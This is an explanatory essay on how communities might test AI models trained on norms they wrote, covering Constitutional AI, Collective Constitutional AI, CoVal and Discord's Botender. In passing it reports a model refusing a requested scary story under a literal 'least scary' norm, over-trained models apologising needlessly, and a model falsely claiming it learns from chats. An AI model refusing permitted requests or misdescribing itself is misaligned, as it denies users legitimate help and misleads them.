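# Community Acceptance Testing of AI Models Trained on Community-Written Norms

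## What is a norm-tuned model, and what is an acceptance test by its community?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. The developer usually decides how the model should behave, but in recent years a few groups have tried giving part of that decision to a community, which may be a sample of a country's adults, a profession, or people who share some predicament. The members write rules or principles for the model, called norms, and the people who propose, vote on or draft them are the norm authors. A norm-tuned model is one whose weights the developer has changed by training it on signals derived from the norms.

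An acceptance test takes place after a system is built. The people it is for test it and decide whether to accept it, using a decision rule fixed in advance. The idea comes from software procurement, and very few communities have applied anything like it to a norm-tuned model.

### How training changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and adjust the weights until the model is more likely to produce answers like them. Preference training instead relies on comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When people make the choices, the method is called reinforcement learning from human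 feedback.

That method leaves the model's values implicit in a set of labels too large for anyone to read through. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced some of those labels with a short written list of principles. Their method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt meant to provoke something harmful, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune on the rewrites. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers under a principle, and its choices replace human harmlessness labels in training the preference model. The labels for helpfulness still came from people. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, are drawn to the document itself because people can read, cite and argue with it.

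Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic chose their principles ad hoc for research and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redo them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) followed this suggestion with 1,002 American adults. Its procedure is the best-documented way to train a model on a community's statements.

### One norm, from statement to answer

Under one norm, a model advising people who have come home after long prison sentences should suggest a lawyer before a parole officer. The example that follows is invented, but it is based on a real norm. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco organisation, worked with a group called the Second Life Project, and CIP's *Community Models* reports that the group's constitution put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. The group's members reasoned that therapists on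 a parole department's payroll can pass on what a client tells them, and that standard advice can put a formerly incarcerated person at risk.

A member submits a statement that the AI should tell people to talk to a lawyer before they talk to their parole officer, but she doesn't give her reason. Moderators then screen the submissions. Huang and colleagues received 1,127 statements and kept 275, after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and requests that training could not deliver, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. If the member had written that the AI must keep her words from her parole officer, which is closer to what she fears, moderators might well have removed that statement as something training could not deliver, because confidentiality depends on who holds the chat logs and changing the model's weights cannot secure it.

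Members vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements that other members wrote. A vote shows whether someone likes a sentence, but not what they take it to mean. Two voters can both click "agree" when one has every contact with the officer in mind and the other only the case where the officer alleges a violation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can share a principle and still differ over how a model should carry it out. The cut-off causes a separate problem, because it excludes a norm that scores just below it, however much that norm matters to the few people it protects. The researchers ranked statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the approval rates of the opinion groups, so that one opposed group pulls it down. They then took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which put the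 cut-off at a score of 0.723.

Constitutional AI needs principles that can decide between two texts, so the researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The parole norm might become an instruction to choose the response that most encourages the user to seek legal advice before contacting a parole officer. The member had described an order of steps, but the word "most" turns the norm into a matter of degree, so the answer that pushes lawyers harder is preferred even when the user only wanted the parole office's opening hours. If an editor merges the norm with another about pointing people to professional help, "before" may drop out, and the order of steps the member meant would be lost.

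The next step is to compare two draft answers to the same prompt. Suppose someone on parole writes that they got home twenty minutes after curfew. Draft A advises calling the parole officer at once and being honest. Draft B advises calling a lawyer or the public defender first. A separate feedback model receives both drafts and the principle, and assigns each draft a probability of being the better one. In this example it gives B the higher probability, and the training software adds the result to the training data.

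Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, so Draft A might have won the same pair under a principle about honesty. Random drawing worked well for them because many of their principles were close variations on avoiding harm, and mixing them made the preference model more robust. A community's norms are likely to be more varied, and drawing among them at random dilutes a specific norm. With 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, each of the 16 principles was used in about 11,400, but if the list had contained 95 principles, each would have been used in only about 1,900.

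Few of those prompts, if any, would have concerned parole. They came from paid workers trying to bait a model into saying harmful things, and from a model imitating the workers. Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts for their publicly written constitution as for Anthropic's, and afterwards thought that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have been better. Without prompts about parole, the feedback model applies the lawyer principle to answers about hacking a neighbour's wifi. It also picks one of the two drafts as better even if both send the user straight to the officer.

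**The weight update.** The preference model learns from all these comparisons to give each response a single score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise that score. Bai and colleagues also trained their preference model on 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness. The member's sentence has now become a tendency in the model's responses, which too much training can distort. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models turned harsh or padded their answers with stock comfort, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A parole model with the same fault would end every reply by recommending a lawyer, and its users would learn to skip the last paragraph. When two norms conflict, Huang and colleagues left the trade-off to the model.

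Late one evening, a user writes that her parole officer has texted and wants a reply within the hour. She has no lawyer. A model that tells her to consult one before replying has followed the norm's wording, but may have gotten her in trouble for not answering. A model that drafts a short, neutral reply and adds the public defender's number has arguably broken the wording and done what the norm's author wanted. The norm's text does not settle which answer is the breach, meaning the output that a panel of community members would judge to break the norm.

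Some of these losses come more from the 2022 method than from training on written norms in general. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains why its Claude models should behave in certain ways. Claude uses it to produce training material, including conversations, sample responses and rankings of responses. A similar scheme could include the reason for each of a community's norms, which might repair the first of these losses. But Anthropic wrote the constitution itself, with comments from outside experts, and warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

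### Norms in the weights and norms in the instructions

The Second Life Project's norm never went through the second half of this chain. CIP describes a system that, while the model runs, checks each user's question against the community's constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the principles and refines it before the user sees it. This is a norm-prompted system, in which the model receives the norms as instructions and its weights stay unchanged.

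A norm-tuned model and a norm-prompted system may look identical to a user, but a tester has to distinguish them. In a norm-prompted system, the full wording of the norm is present every time, so the losses from pairwise comparison and over-training do not arise, though the model can still misinterpret the norm or give it too little weight. Someone can correct the system by editing the text in an afternoon, whereas a norm-tuned model needs more training. But an operator can also swap the underlying model overnight, and the same instructions may then produce different behaviour. A verdict on either kind therefore holds for one version in one configuration. A good result for a norm-prompted system also does not show that training on the same norms would have worked.

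### Where the acceptance test comes from

In a working paper for the 1968 NATO Software Engineering Conference, A.I. Llewelyn and R.F. Wickens noted that British government contracts had included acceptance tests of computer hardware for about eight years. Software had since become the weak point of most installations, and they wanted it to undergo acceptance tests too. They distinguished the producer's own testing, which shows that a product is fit to release, from testing on the customer's behalf, which has to give the customer enough confidence to pay.

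*An Overview of Computer Software Acceptance Testing* (Wallace, 1986), written for the US National Bureau of Standards, defines acceptance testing as formal testing that determines whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria and enables the customer to decide whether to accept it. Unlike other kinds of testing, which look for errors, acceptance testing has to show that the system is acceptable to the customer, though it may also find errors.

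For that the criteria must be ones a system can fail. Wallace's example of a useless criterion is "fast response time", and the remedy is to name the operation and allow it one second. A good many community norms are of the "fast response time" sort. The parole norm can do better. A community might require that, over 100 questions from people on parole, no more than two answers send the user to the officer first. (The figures are made up. Choosing real ones is hard.)

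It also matters who writes the test cases. Wallace warns that developers may design tests around the features they already know work, and advises customers to try stressful and unusual cases. O'Reilly's *Acceptance Testing*, an extract from the textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, recommends cases designed to show that the program does not meet its contract. The customer accepts the program if none of the cases shows this.

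*Guide to Software Acceptance* (Wallace and Cherniavsky, 1990) allows for rejection, partial acceptance or total acceptance, judged against criteria set beforehand. It also distinguishes the buyer, who is responsible for the decision, from the user, who may be someone else. The analogy with communities is weaker here, because people on parole would use the model but a charity or a public agency would probably procure it. In ordinary procurement, the buyer's rejection has force because acceptance under the contract means payment or the developer's release from further work, whereas a community that has written norms but signed no contract has no payment to withhold.

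Still, the definition distinguishes an acceptance test from a benchmark, a satisfaction survey and an audit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare models, and nobody has to act on the score. A satisfaction survey measures how people feel about a system, but users can be happy with answers that break the norm every time. Bad legal advice, for example, may be pleasant to read. Auditors search for failures and report them, but someone else must decide how many are too many. An acceptance test can use material from any of these methods, but it adds a rule for turning results into a decision, and the people the system is for apply that rule.

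Communities can organise such a test as a participatory audit or a deliberative review panel. In an audit, members of an affected community search for the system's failures themselves. The search becomes an acceptance test once there is a rule for how to act on the findings, for instance that a single answer urging a user to confess to a parole officer stops the release. In a panel, which works more like a citizens' jury, a small group hears the arguments, discusses them and gives a verdict on a set of outputs. An audit is better for finding rare failures that only an insider would think to look for, while a panel is better for deciding whether an odd answer, like the one to the late-night text, is a failure at all.

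### How much power the testers hold

Both forms can leave the community without real power. Arnstein (1969) ranked citizen participation in American planning programmes on a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, in which officials "educate" or "cure" the people they have invited. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens real power over the outcome. Her examples of consultation include attitude surveys, and she considered consultation alone a sham because nothing guarantees that the answers will affect the decision. A developer who shows a panel some outputs and releases the model regardless of its response is only consulting it, whereas a panel that can stop the release holds delegated power. Beltoft and colleagues ask anyone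 who designs a participatory process for an AI constitution to state which rung it occupies and why. They do not consider a purely advisory process illegitimate, but they distinguish it from one with binding authority.

The evaluation literature makes a second distinction, between participation as data collection and shared control over an evaluation's questions, interpretation and use. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, credits it to J. Bradley Cousins and Elizabeth Whitmore's *Framing Participatory Evaluation* (1998). Members who label outputs that a developer has selected are supplying data. If they also choose the prompts, interpret the results and decide how to use them, they share control. This distinction is separate from Arnstein's ladder, because a panel could hold a veto and still see only the outputs the developer chose to show it, or it could run an excellent inquiry that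 nobody has to act on.

Mushkani compiled an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects and coded each by the stage or stages of the system's life cycle at which people took part.

| Stage | Projects (of 131) |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

In Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects, people mostly help define what a system is for and later evaluate or oversee it. They seldom take part in the stages in between, when a model is trained on the norms. The atlas lists 57 projects under evaluation, but 57 is not the number of acceptance tests, because the label covers any documented influence on how a system was assessed. Only six projects have participatory audit as their main form of participation. The atlas is also incomplete. Mushkani searched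 mainly English- and German-language sources, half the projects are in North America or Europe, and local efforts that never published a web page could not be included.

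## Why ask the people who wrote the norms to judge the model?

In 2023 Huang and colleagues trained a model on norms from 1,002 American adults, but the people who supplied the norms took no part in judging whether the model followed those norms. The researchers instead hired American workers from Surge AI, a company that supplies paid raters, for at least $15.50 an hour. Developers often test models this way, and the researchers were reusing methods and code from Anthropic's earlier work.

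### Collective Constitutional AI and its hired raters

The people who wrote the norms had some reason to expect a larger role. The voting page told them that their rules would "directly instruct" the chatbot and that they would play a part in decision-making at a leading AI lab, but their part ended with the vote. The researchers stored random ID numbers and no names, so they would probably have had to contact participants again through the survey company that recruited them.

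Huang and colleagues turned the selected statements into 75 principles and trained a model on them, which they called Public. They trained a second model, Standard, in the same way but on Anthropic's own 58 principles. Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial Anthropic model of the same size, served as a reference point.

| Measure | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
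| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness or harmfulness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The first two rows show that swapping the norms did not damage the model's general ability. The researchers also ran BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine categories. The difference was comparatively large for disability. The public's list, unlike Anthropic's, has a norm about accessibility for disabled people, so this result came fairly close to testing a norm. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of American survey respondents, the Public model was two to three percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang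 and colleagues think this is because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often.

For the last two rows, each rater chatted with two models at once and picked the reply they preferred at every turn. The researchers collected 500 comparisons for each pair of models and converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A gap of 22 points is small, since on the usual Elo scale the higher-scoring model wins only about 53% of the time.

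The paper is also inconsistent about which model came out ahead. Its table labels the last row "Harmfulness", which would make the Standard model worse. The text gives the same numbers for harmlessness, which would make the Standard model better, and then concludes that people found it slightly more "helpful". Harmlessness is the most likely reading, because a higher Elo score normally means more wins. Under either label, the raters could hardly tell the two models apart. The paper calls the difference only just statistically significant, and in an October 2023 blog post Huang and colleagues had reported no significant difference.

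A bigger problem is that nobody measured whether the model followed the norms. Huang and colleagues define success as behaviour consistent with the public's preferences, but admit they had no direct measure of it. The raters judged general helpfulness and harmlessness, without reference to the 75 norms.

The researchers looked at some answers themselves. Two of them read both lists of principles and wrote prompts meant to make the models answer differently. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model declined, which the researchers attributed to the norm "Choose the response that is least scary". Read literally, the norm favours the refusal. But the person who proposed it may have meant that a chatbot shouldn't menace its users, and may enjoy scary stories.

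Two other examples are odder. Under one norm, the model should choose the response least likely to give information without high confidence that it is valid. When the researchers quoted this norm to the Public model and asked whether it agreed, it replied that accuracy should be a high priority, but that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency. The researchers recorded this as agreement, though it reads more like a polite rejection. They also asked the models whether they could learn new things. The Public model answered "Absolutely!" and said that it got smarter with more data, which the researchers linked to a norm about learning from mistakes. The Standard model answered that new experiences did not change it. That was nearer the truth, and the public's list also includes a norm favoring the response that is "as truthful as possible".

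A reader who didn't write these norms can still doubt the answers, but someone has to ask whether each answer serves the norm's purpose. Nobody asked the Surge raters that question.

Huang and colleagues did, however, reject early versions of their model, which replied to "hey" by apologising for their previous responses and calling them inappropriate and harmful. They found these models annoying, traced the fault to giving harmlessness data too much weight, and trained again. In effect, they made an acceptance decision themselves, as the model's developers.

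### The case for norm authors

**They know what they meant.** Some of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* are almost impossible to apply without help from the people who wrote them. Examples include choosing the response that is "more convenient", the one with "the least jealousy towards humans", and the one that is "most acceptable". A hired rater can only guess what would break such a norm, while the person who wrote it could presumably explain in a sentence.

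The best reply is that many of these norms have no single author. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements from different people, and participants voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 statements on average. A typical participant therefore never voted on most of the norms the group "wrote", and has no inside knowledge of what they mean.

Even a small group that works closely together may interpret the same norms differently. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes three senior scholars in Qatar and Turkey who had shaped a framework of Islamic ethics and spent about a year turning it into training examples with their teams. They then compared answers from models trained with and without those examples, without knowing which was which. All three preferred the tuned model overall, but their agreement on individual prompts was low. Fleiss'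 kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.142. So the scholars seem to have known in general what they wanted from a model, but one scholar's verdict on a single answer was a poor predictor of the other two.

**They notice local failures.** The parole norm is again an example. If a model tells a user who is struggling after prison to be completely open with the therapist the parole department assigned, a Surge rater would probably find the advice kind and sensible. The members of the Second Life Project would remember that the department pays the therapist, and would see the danger at once.

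Sencar and colleagues found similar failures. Some answers were fluent and factually sound but avoided the moral question the user had asked. Others confused what Muslims had done historically with what the tradition teaches, or brought an Islamic framing to a question that did not call for one. A rater checking for general helpfulness could easily have passed all of these.

A strong reply is that the knowledge comes from having been on parole, or from decades of studying Islamic law, and writing the norm adds little to it. Someone on parole who had never heard of the project would spot the problem with the therapist answer just as fast. The argument therefore justifies putting insiders on the panel, but it favours norm authors only to the extent that they are insiders, and the 1,002 Americans were not insiders to anything in particular.

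**They can say that the norm was wrong.** An outside rater with a list of norms can report whether an answer follows them. If the refusal to tell a scary story follows the norm, the rater has to pass it. Someone who helped write the norm can look at the refusal and say that the norm is bad, with some authority because it was their group's norm.

People change their criteria when they see what a model produces. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who graded a language model's outputs with a tool that helped them write automatic checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. The researchers call this criteria drift and compare it to a teacher revising a marking scheme partway through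 a pile of essays. The participants were programmers grading their own software task, so the study is indirect evidence about communities. But if specialists can't fully state their criteria in advance for a task as routine as pulling names out of tweets, a community is unlikely to manage it for advice to people on parole.

### The case against

The drift study also supplies the most awkward evidence for the other side. Two of the practitioners first required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing that the outputs varied, both wanted to require this of only most items. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have relaxed it to suit what the model could do, and an observer can't tell which. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about domain experts and lay users who revised their criteria after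 reading outputs. Norm authors are often partly experts and partly lay users. The paper treats the change as less worrying in lay users, who may need to see outputs before they can tell what would serve them, than in experts, whose criteria are supposed to rest on what they already know.

Hindsight may also distort an author's memory of what she meant. After seeing what the model does, she may sincerely report that her norm always meant that. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a conjuring trick to reverse some of their answers. When the participants went back over the form, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. The setting is very different from a review panel, but if people can lose track of a moral opinion within minutes,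 an author's memory of what she meant by one sentence several months ago may also be unreliable.

The best answer to both worries is to write more down at the start. If the person who wrote the parole norm had recorded her reason, along with one answer she would accept and one she would not, the panel could check her later reading against her earlier one. Huang and colleagues concluded afterwards that they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour while collecting their norms, which would have let some of the drift happen before training. A panel can also judge the present model against the norm as it stood and save any revision for the next version. These steps don't make memory reliable, but they leave a record that others can inspect.

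A simpler objection is that people who have put work into a set of norms may want the model to succeed, and may forgive it too much. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that in earlier experiments, people who were tricked into thinking they had picked an option justified it and liked it more afterwards. If people can become attached to a choice they never made, they might also become attached to norms they did write.

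Sencar and colleagues looked for something close to this. Each of the three scholars led a team and had written 50 of the 150 test prompts, so the researchers could compare how the scholars judged answers to their own prompts and to other people's. Across all comparisons, the leader of Team 1 chose a tuned model in 50.0% of judgements on his or her own prompts and 20.7% on the others', which looks like favouritism. The leaders of Teams 2 and 3 chose a tuned model less often on their own prompts than on the others' (45.0% against 61.9% and 47.3% against 65.3%).

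However, these figures don't separate the judge's leanings from the difficulty of the prompts, so it is more informative to compare judges on the same prompts. When the scholars compared the untuned model with the one trained on their example answers, Team 1's leader preferred the tuned model on 64% of Team 1's prompts. The other two scholars preferred it on 94% and 82% of them, so Team 1's questions seem to have suited the tuned model. Team 3's results look more like favouritism, since the scholar who wrote the prompts preferred the tuned model on 62% of them and the others on 24% and 36%. But when the scholars judged a second tuned model, which had also learned from their preferences between answers, that scholar's figure on the same prompts fell to 42%, and one colleague's was slightly higher. There is no consistent sign that the scholars favoured the tuned models on their own prompts.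 The test can't detect attachment to the framework itself, because all three judges had helped to shape it and no outsider judged the same answers.

Blind comparison is the usual defence against attachment, and it worked reasonably well here. Hired raters also have interests of their own, such as getting through the batch. Authors may also be harsh judges. In that first comparison, Team 1's leader judged that both models had failed in 32% of cases, against 6% and 5.3% for the other two.

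The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that this leaves out people who wrote no norms. Norm authors were invited, had the time, and passed the screening. Huang and colleagues asked prospective participants what they had recently discussed with friends and family and what news they had read, and admitted only those who ticked generative AI both times. This was reasonable, since pilots without the filter drew a lot of nonsense. But people who had never heard of generative AI might also use the model or be discussed in its output, and in the spring of 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

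Authors can also be hostile to the people their norms affect. Huang and colleagues report, in a list of their harder decisions, that moderators removed a statement proposing that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record". If the statement had stayed in the exercise and won the vote, a panel of norm authors could have judged the model perfectly faithful even though it turned away everyone with a criminal record.

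Defenders of norm authors can reply that the authors were never meant to be the only judges. The authors have a special claim to judge whether a model has kept to its norms, but not whether the people it affects can live with it. A panel could include both the authors and the people affected, and report each group's verdict separately. That seems right, but accepting it means that a verdict from the authors alone, however careful, should not count as acceptance by the community.

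### CoVal: rubric authors and newcomers judge the same answers

So far the dispute has relied mostly on argument and on evidence from neighbouring fields. A direct test would compare how norm authors and outsiders judge the same answers. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) came close to this at OpenAI in *CoVal*, although they were asking a different question.

In their first study, about 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. This produced a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of concrete criteria for scoring an answer. After cleaning, 986 prompts and roughly 15,000 criteria remained. The criteria are very narrow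 norms, each written for a single question.

Hitzig and colleagues turned the rubrics into scores in two ways. One of them, CoVal-full, keeps every usable criterion, about 15 per prompt, including ones that conflict. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest sum that any answer could reach. The fourth root gives criteria with more raters a modest advantage. With the same average rating, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a single person rated. Participants never saw each other's written-in criteria, so each of those had only one rater, its author. The formula therefore favors the ready-made criteria over the ones participants wrote themselves.

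CoVal-core is shorter. The researchers used a language model and some human review to merge overlapping criteria and keep up to four highly rated ones that were meant to be compatible. An answer's score is the share of these criteria that it meets.

In one of their examples, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The four core criteria are to encourage the parent to express unconditional love, to keep a neutral tone, to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, and to include at least three conversation starters and a short script. GPT-5-Chat was credited with two of the four and scored 0.5, while GPT-5-Thinking was credited with all four and scored 1. Both models received credit for the affirmation, but it is hard to find in GPT-5-Chat's answer, which leaves a blank for whatever "our family" believes. The person who asked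 for that affirmation might well have marked it as missing. The affirmation is also in tension with the neutral tone, despite the effort to remove conflicts between criteria.

For the follow-up, 685 of the original participants came back, which leaves open who dropped out, and 297 new people from 31 countries joined them. The returning authors saw only prompts they had already worked on. The study covered 140 prompts, with three answers to each:

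- the answer that the crowd had ranked highest in the first study;
- a version of it that a language model had rewritten up to three times, working in one more criterion from the rubric each time;
- a version with the same number of rewrites, but with no sight of the rubric and only general helpfulness and clarity as the aim.

The third answer is a sensible control for the possibility that people preferred the rubric-based rewrite simply because somebody had polished it. However, the returning authors had already seen the original answer but not the other two, which weakens the comparison.

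Each rater ranked the three answers. For each pair, leaving out ties, Hitzig and colleagues checked whether the rater had preferred the answer with the higher rubric score. Raters did so a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This held for both versions of the rubric, and for both returning authors and newcomers.

Whether sixty per cent is a poor result depends on how much the raters disagree with each other. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. A score that favours A matches the choices of 70 of them, which is the most any score can match, while two people picked at random will make the same choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Hitzig and colleagues calculated this agreement between pairs of raters and plotted it beside the win rates, so that readers could judge the rubrics against it.

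The disagreement largely averages out when the target is the crowd's ranking. For each prompt, the researchers averaged all the raters' rankings into one and compared it with the order given by the rubric scores. With three pairs of answers per prompt, CoVal-full ordered 75% of the pairs the same way as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%. If a crowd splits 60 to 40 in favour of one answer, scoring that answer higher matches the crowd's ranking but not the preference of the other 40%.

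In the appendix, the figures for the four answers in the original study were only 0.61 and 0.58, even though the same people had written the criteria with those answers in front of them. This is surprising because scores usually do worse on new material. Hitzig and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, since the original answers covered a wider range of scores. But they also found that wider gaps between scores make the crowd's preference easier to predict, which should have helped the original set. Perhaps both rewrites in the follow-up were better than the original answer, and the rubric scores reflected part of that improvement. The win rate pools all the pairs, so it can't show whether this happened.

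Win rates stayed close to 60% for both norm authors and newcomers, which counts against both the claim that authors have special insight into the criteria and the fear that they are biased towards their own text. Either insight or bias should have made the rubric scores predict authors' choices better than newcomers' choices, since biased authors would have favoured the answers that followed their text. For contested questions of general interest, outsiders' preferences therefore seem to track a crowd's rubric about as well as its authors' preferences do.

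CoVal is weaker evidence for a community like the Second Life Project. Each CoVal rubric pools the ratings of many people, so a returning participant mostly encountered other people's criteria. The raters said which answer they preferred, but they weren't asked whether an answer broke a norm. Knowing about basic income is also very different from having inside knowledge of a community, such as who pays the therapist. Where norms depend on knowledge that outsiders lack, the gap between the people who wrote them and newcomers could still be large, and CoVal was not designed to find it.

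Hitzig and colleagues also used the rubrics to compare five OpenAI models: the chat and thinking versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and an internal "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 that complies with harmful requests more often. All five scored well above 50%, which on CoVal-core means they generally met at least two of the four criteria. The thinking models scored higher than their chat counterparts, and the helpful-only model scored lowest.

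CoVal was not an acceptance test, mainly because Hitzig and colleagues set no pass mark. They argue that a higher score isn't always better, because a crowd's criteria can carry its biases or clash with principles such as safety. They present the scores as a diagnostic and warn against using them as a training target. Participants also judged answers that a language model had rewritten for the study, some of them with criteria as instructions, so they weren't evaluating a norm-tuned model or any model awaiting release. The people who wrote the rubrics could download the data and object if they thought that two criteria out of four was too few, but they had no power over what OpenAI released.

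## What happened when communities tried out models they had shaped?

The people in CoVal judged answers that researchers had prepared for a study. In a few other projects, people shaped a system and could then use it, or at least see what it produced. An early one, *WeBuildAI*, involved no language model. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food to organisations that can use it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a small model of their own judgement, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. Participants could inspect the model that would vote for them, but each person's model was their own, whereas in most of the later projects a whole group shares one system.

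### Three constitutions and few users

CIP, which built its Community Models framework after working with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI, describes what three partner communities wanted from a model. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted one that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English, understood local government, and could explain technical ideas with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with privacy, misinformation and cultural respect, and asked for a model that would suggest local solutions before outside ones. The Second Life Project, besides its parole norm, wanted a model that took account of the trauma of long imprisonment.

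Members of each group wrote the norms themselves and voted on them through Pol.is, an online polling tool. CIP kept only the norms with strong agreement across clusters of voters who held different opinions. All three chatbots were given the norms in their prompts.

All three groups finished their constitutions and deployed a chatbot. CIP reports that the same people often made little use of it afterward. CIP gives no usage figures and describes no formal test of the answers, so the finding is based on its observations and conversations with the groups.

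CIP attributes the low use mainly to the choice of product. It had asked the groups to shape personal chatbots, which people mostly use alone and for their own tasks, and anyone who wants ChatGPT to answer differently can ask it to. CIP also thinks that people tend to come up with abstract values before concrete needs, and that it should have worked out earlier how the chatbots would reach their users. It cites a classic finding that perceived usefulness is the strongest predictor of whether people adopt a technology.

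This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the organisation that ran the project, and it doesn't call the idea of a community constitution into question. A less comfortable explanation is that the chatbots gave worse answers than ChatGPT. CIP comes close to conceding this when it writes that a community-shaped model sounds great until it feels less useful than just prompting ChatGPT. Nobody can tell whether the answers were worse without comparing them.

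Non-use is only weak evidence that a community has rejected a model, because it has too many possible causes. For example, four members of the Second Life Project might have different reasons for not using the chatbot. One might never have opened it. Another might have got a good answer about a missed curfew but gone back to ChatGPT because it was already on his phone. A third might not trust whoever keeps the chat logs. The fourth might have closed the tab after reading a reply that told her to ring her parole officer. Only the fourth would have found a breach of the community's norms, but a usage chart would show the same flat line for all four.

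Low use counts against the assumption that a community that approves a set of norms has also approved the model. These members had backed their principles under a demanding rule, but many still didn't want the product. A vote on a constitution seems to be a poor predictor of what people will think of the resulting system.

CIP concludes that community governance matters most where an institution imposes a system on people, such as a school district's AI tutors, hospital triage or a state court's legal tools. If that is right, usage becomes even less informative. A pupil whose school assigns her an AI tutor can't switch back to ChatGPT, so heavy use wouldn't show whether she or her parents accept it, and someone would have to ask them.

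CIP suggests that later projects start from specific questions that existing models get wrong, and build side-by-side comparisons to show that community models do better on them. Wallace's warning about developers who test the features they already know work applies here, because a comparison designed to show that one side wins is a demonstration rather than a test. A blind comparison that used the group's own questions, and that ChatGPT could win, would have shown whether the answers were at fault.

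### A vote before each change

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets members of a Discord community write their bot's tasks in plain English. Discord is a chat platform on which each community runs its own space, called a server. Many servers have bots that greet newcomers, answer questions or warn people who break the rules, and outsiders usually write them. Each Botender task has a trigger, which sets when the bot should act, and an action, which sets what it should do. Members of six communities used the system and decided which tasks to deploy. One group deployed a task that reacts to "angry or aggressive language" by having the bot talk like an old-time cowboy calming his horse.

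The bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with its weights unchanged, so the norms guided them through prompts rather than training. The norms were also more like job descriptions than a constitution.

When a member drafts a task in Botender, they see how the bot would respond to a few made-up messages. Kuo and colleagues wanted cases that members might disagree about, or that would expose a flaw in the instructions, and they call these case-based provocations. An ordinary test of the cowboy task, in which a user shouts abuse and the cowboy appears, would confirm that the task works but give the group nothing to discuss.

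The software generates them with three parallel chains of language-model prompts. Each chain checks the wording for a different weakness: phrases people could interpret differently, phrases too narrow for their purpose, and instructions that might harm the community, such as by discouraging people from posting.

The cowboy task can illustrate the steps, using an invented message. A detector marks "aggressive language" as ambiguous. To probe the phrase, a generator writes a message in which a player in the gaming channel announces that she is going to destroy everybody tonight, and it records what the message is meant to reveal. The software sends the message to the actual bot and collects its reply. An evaluator reads the exchange and keeps it only if it illustrates the problem, as it would if the cowboy tried to soothe a cheerful player. A selector then picks five cases from all three chains,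 and members can give each one a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They may disagree about whether the cowboy's interruption is enjoyable or tiresome.

The evaluator discards cases that don't show a problem, so bad replies will be more common among the provocations than in ordinary use. The share of thumbs down is therefore not an estimate of how often the bot breaks the norms.

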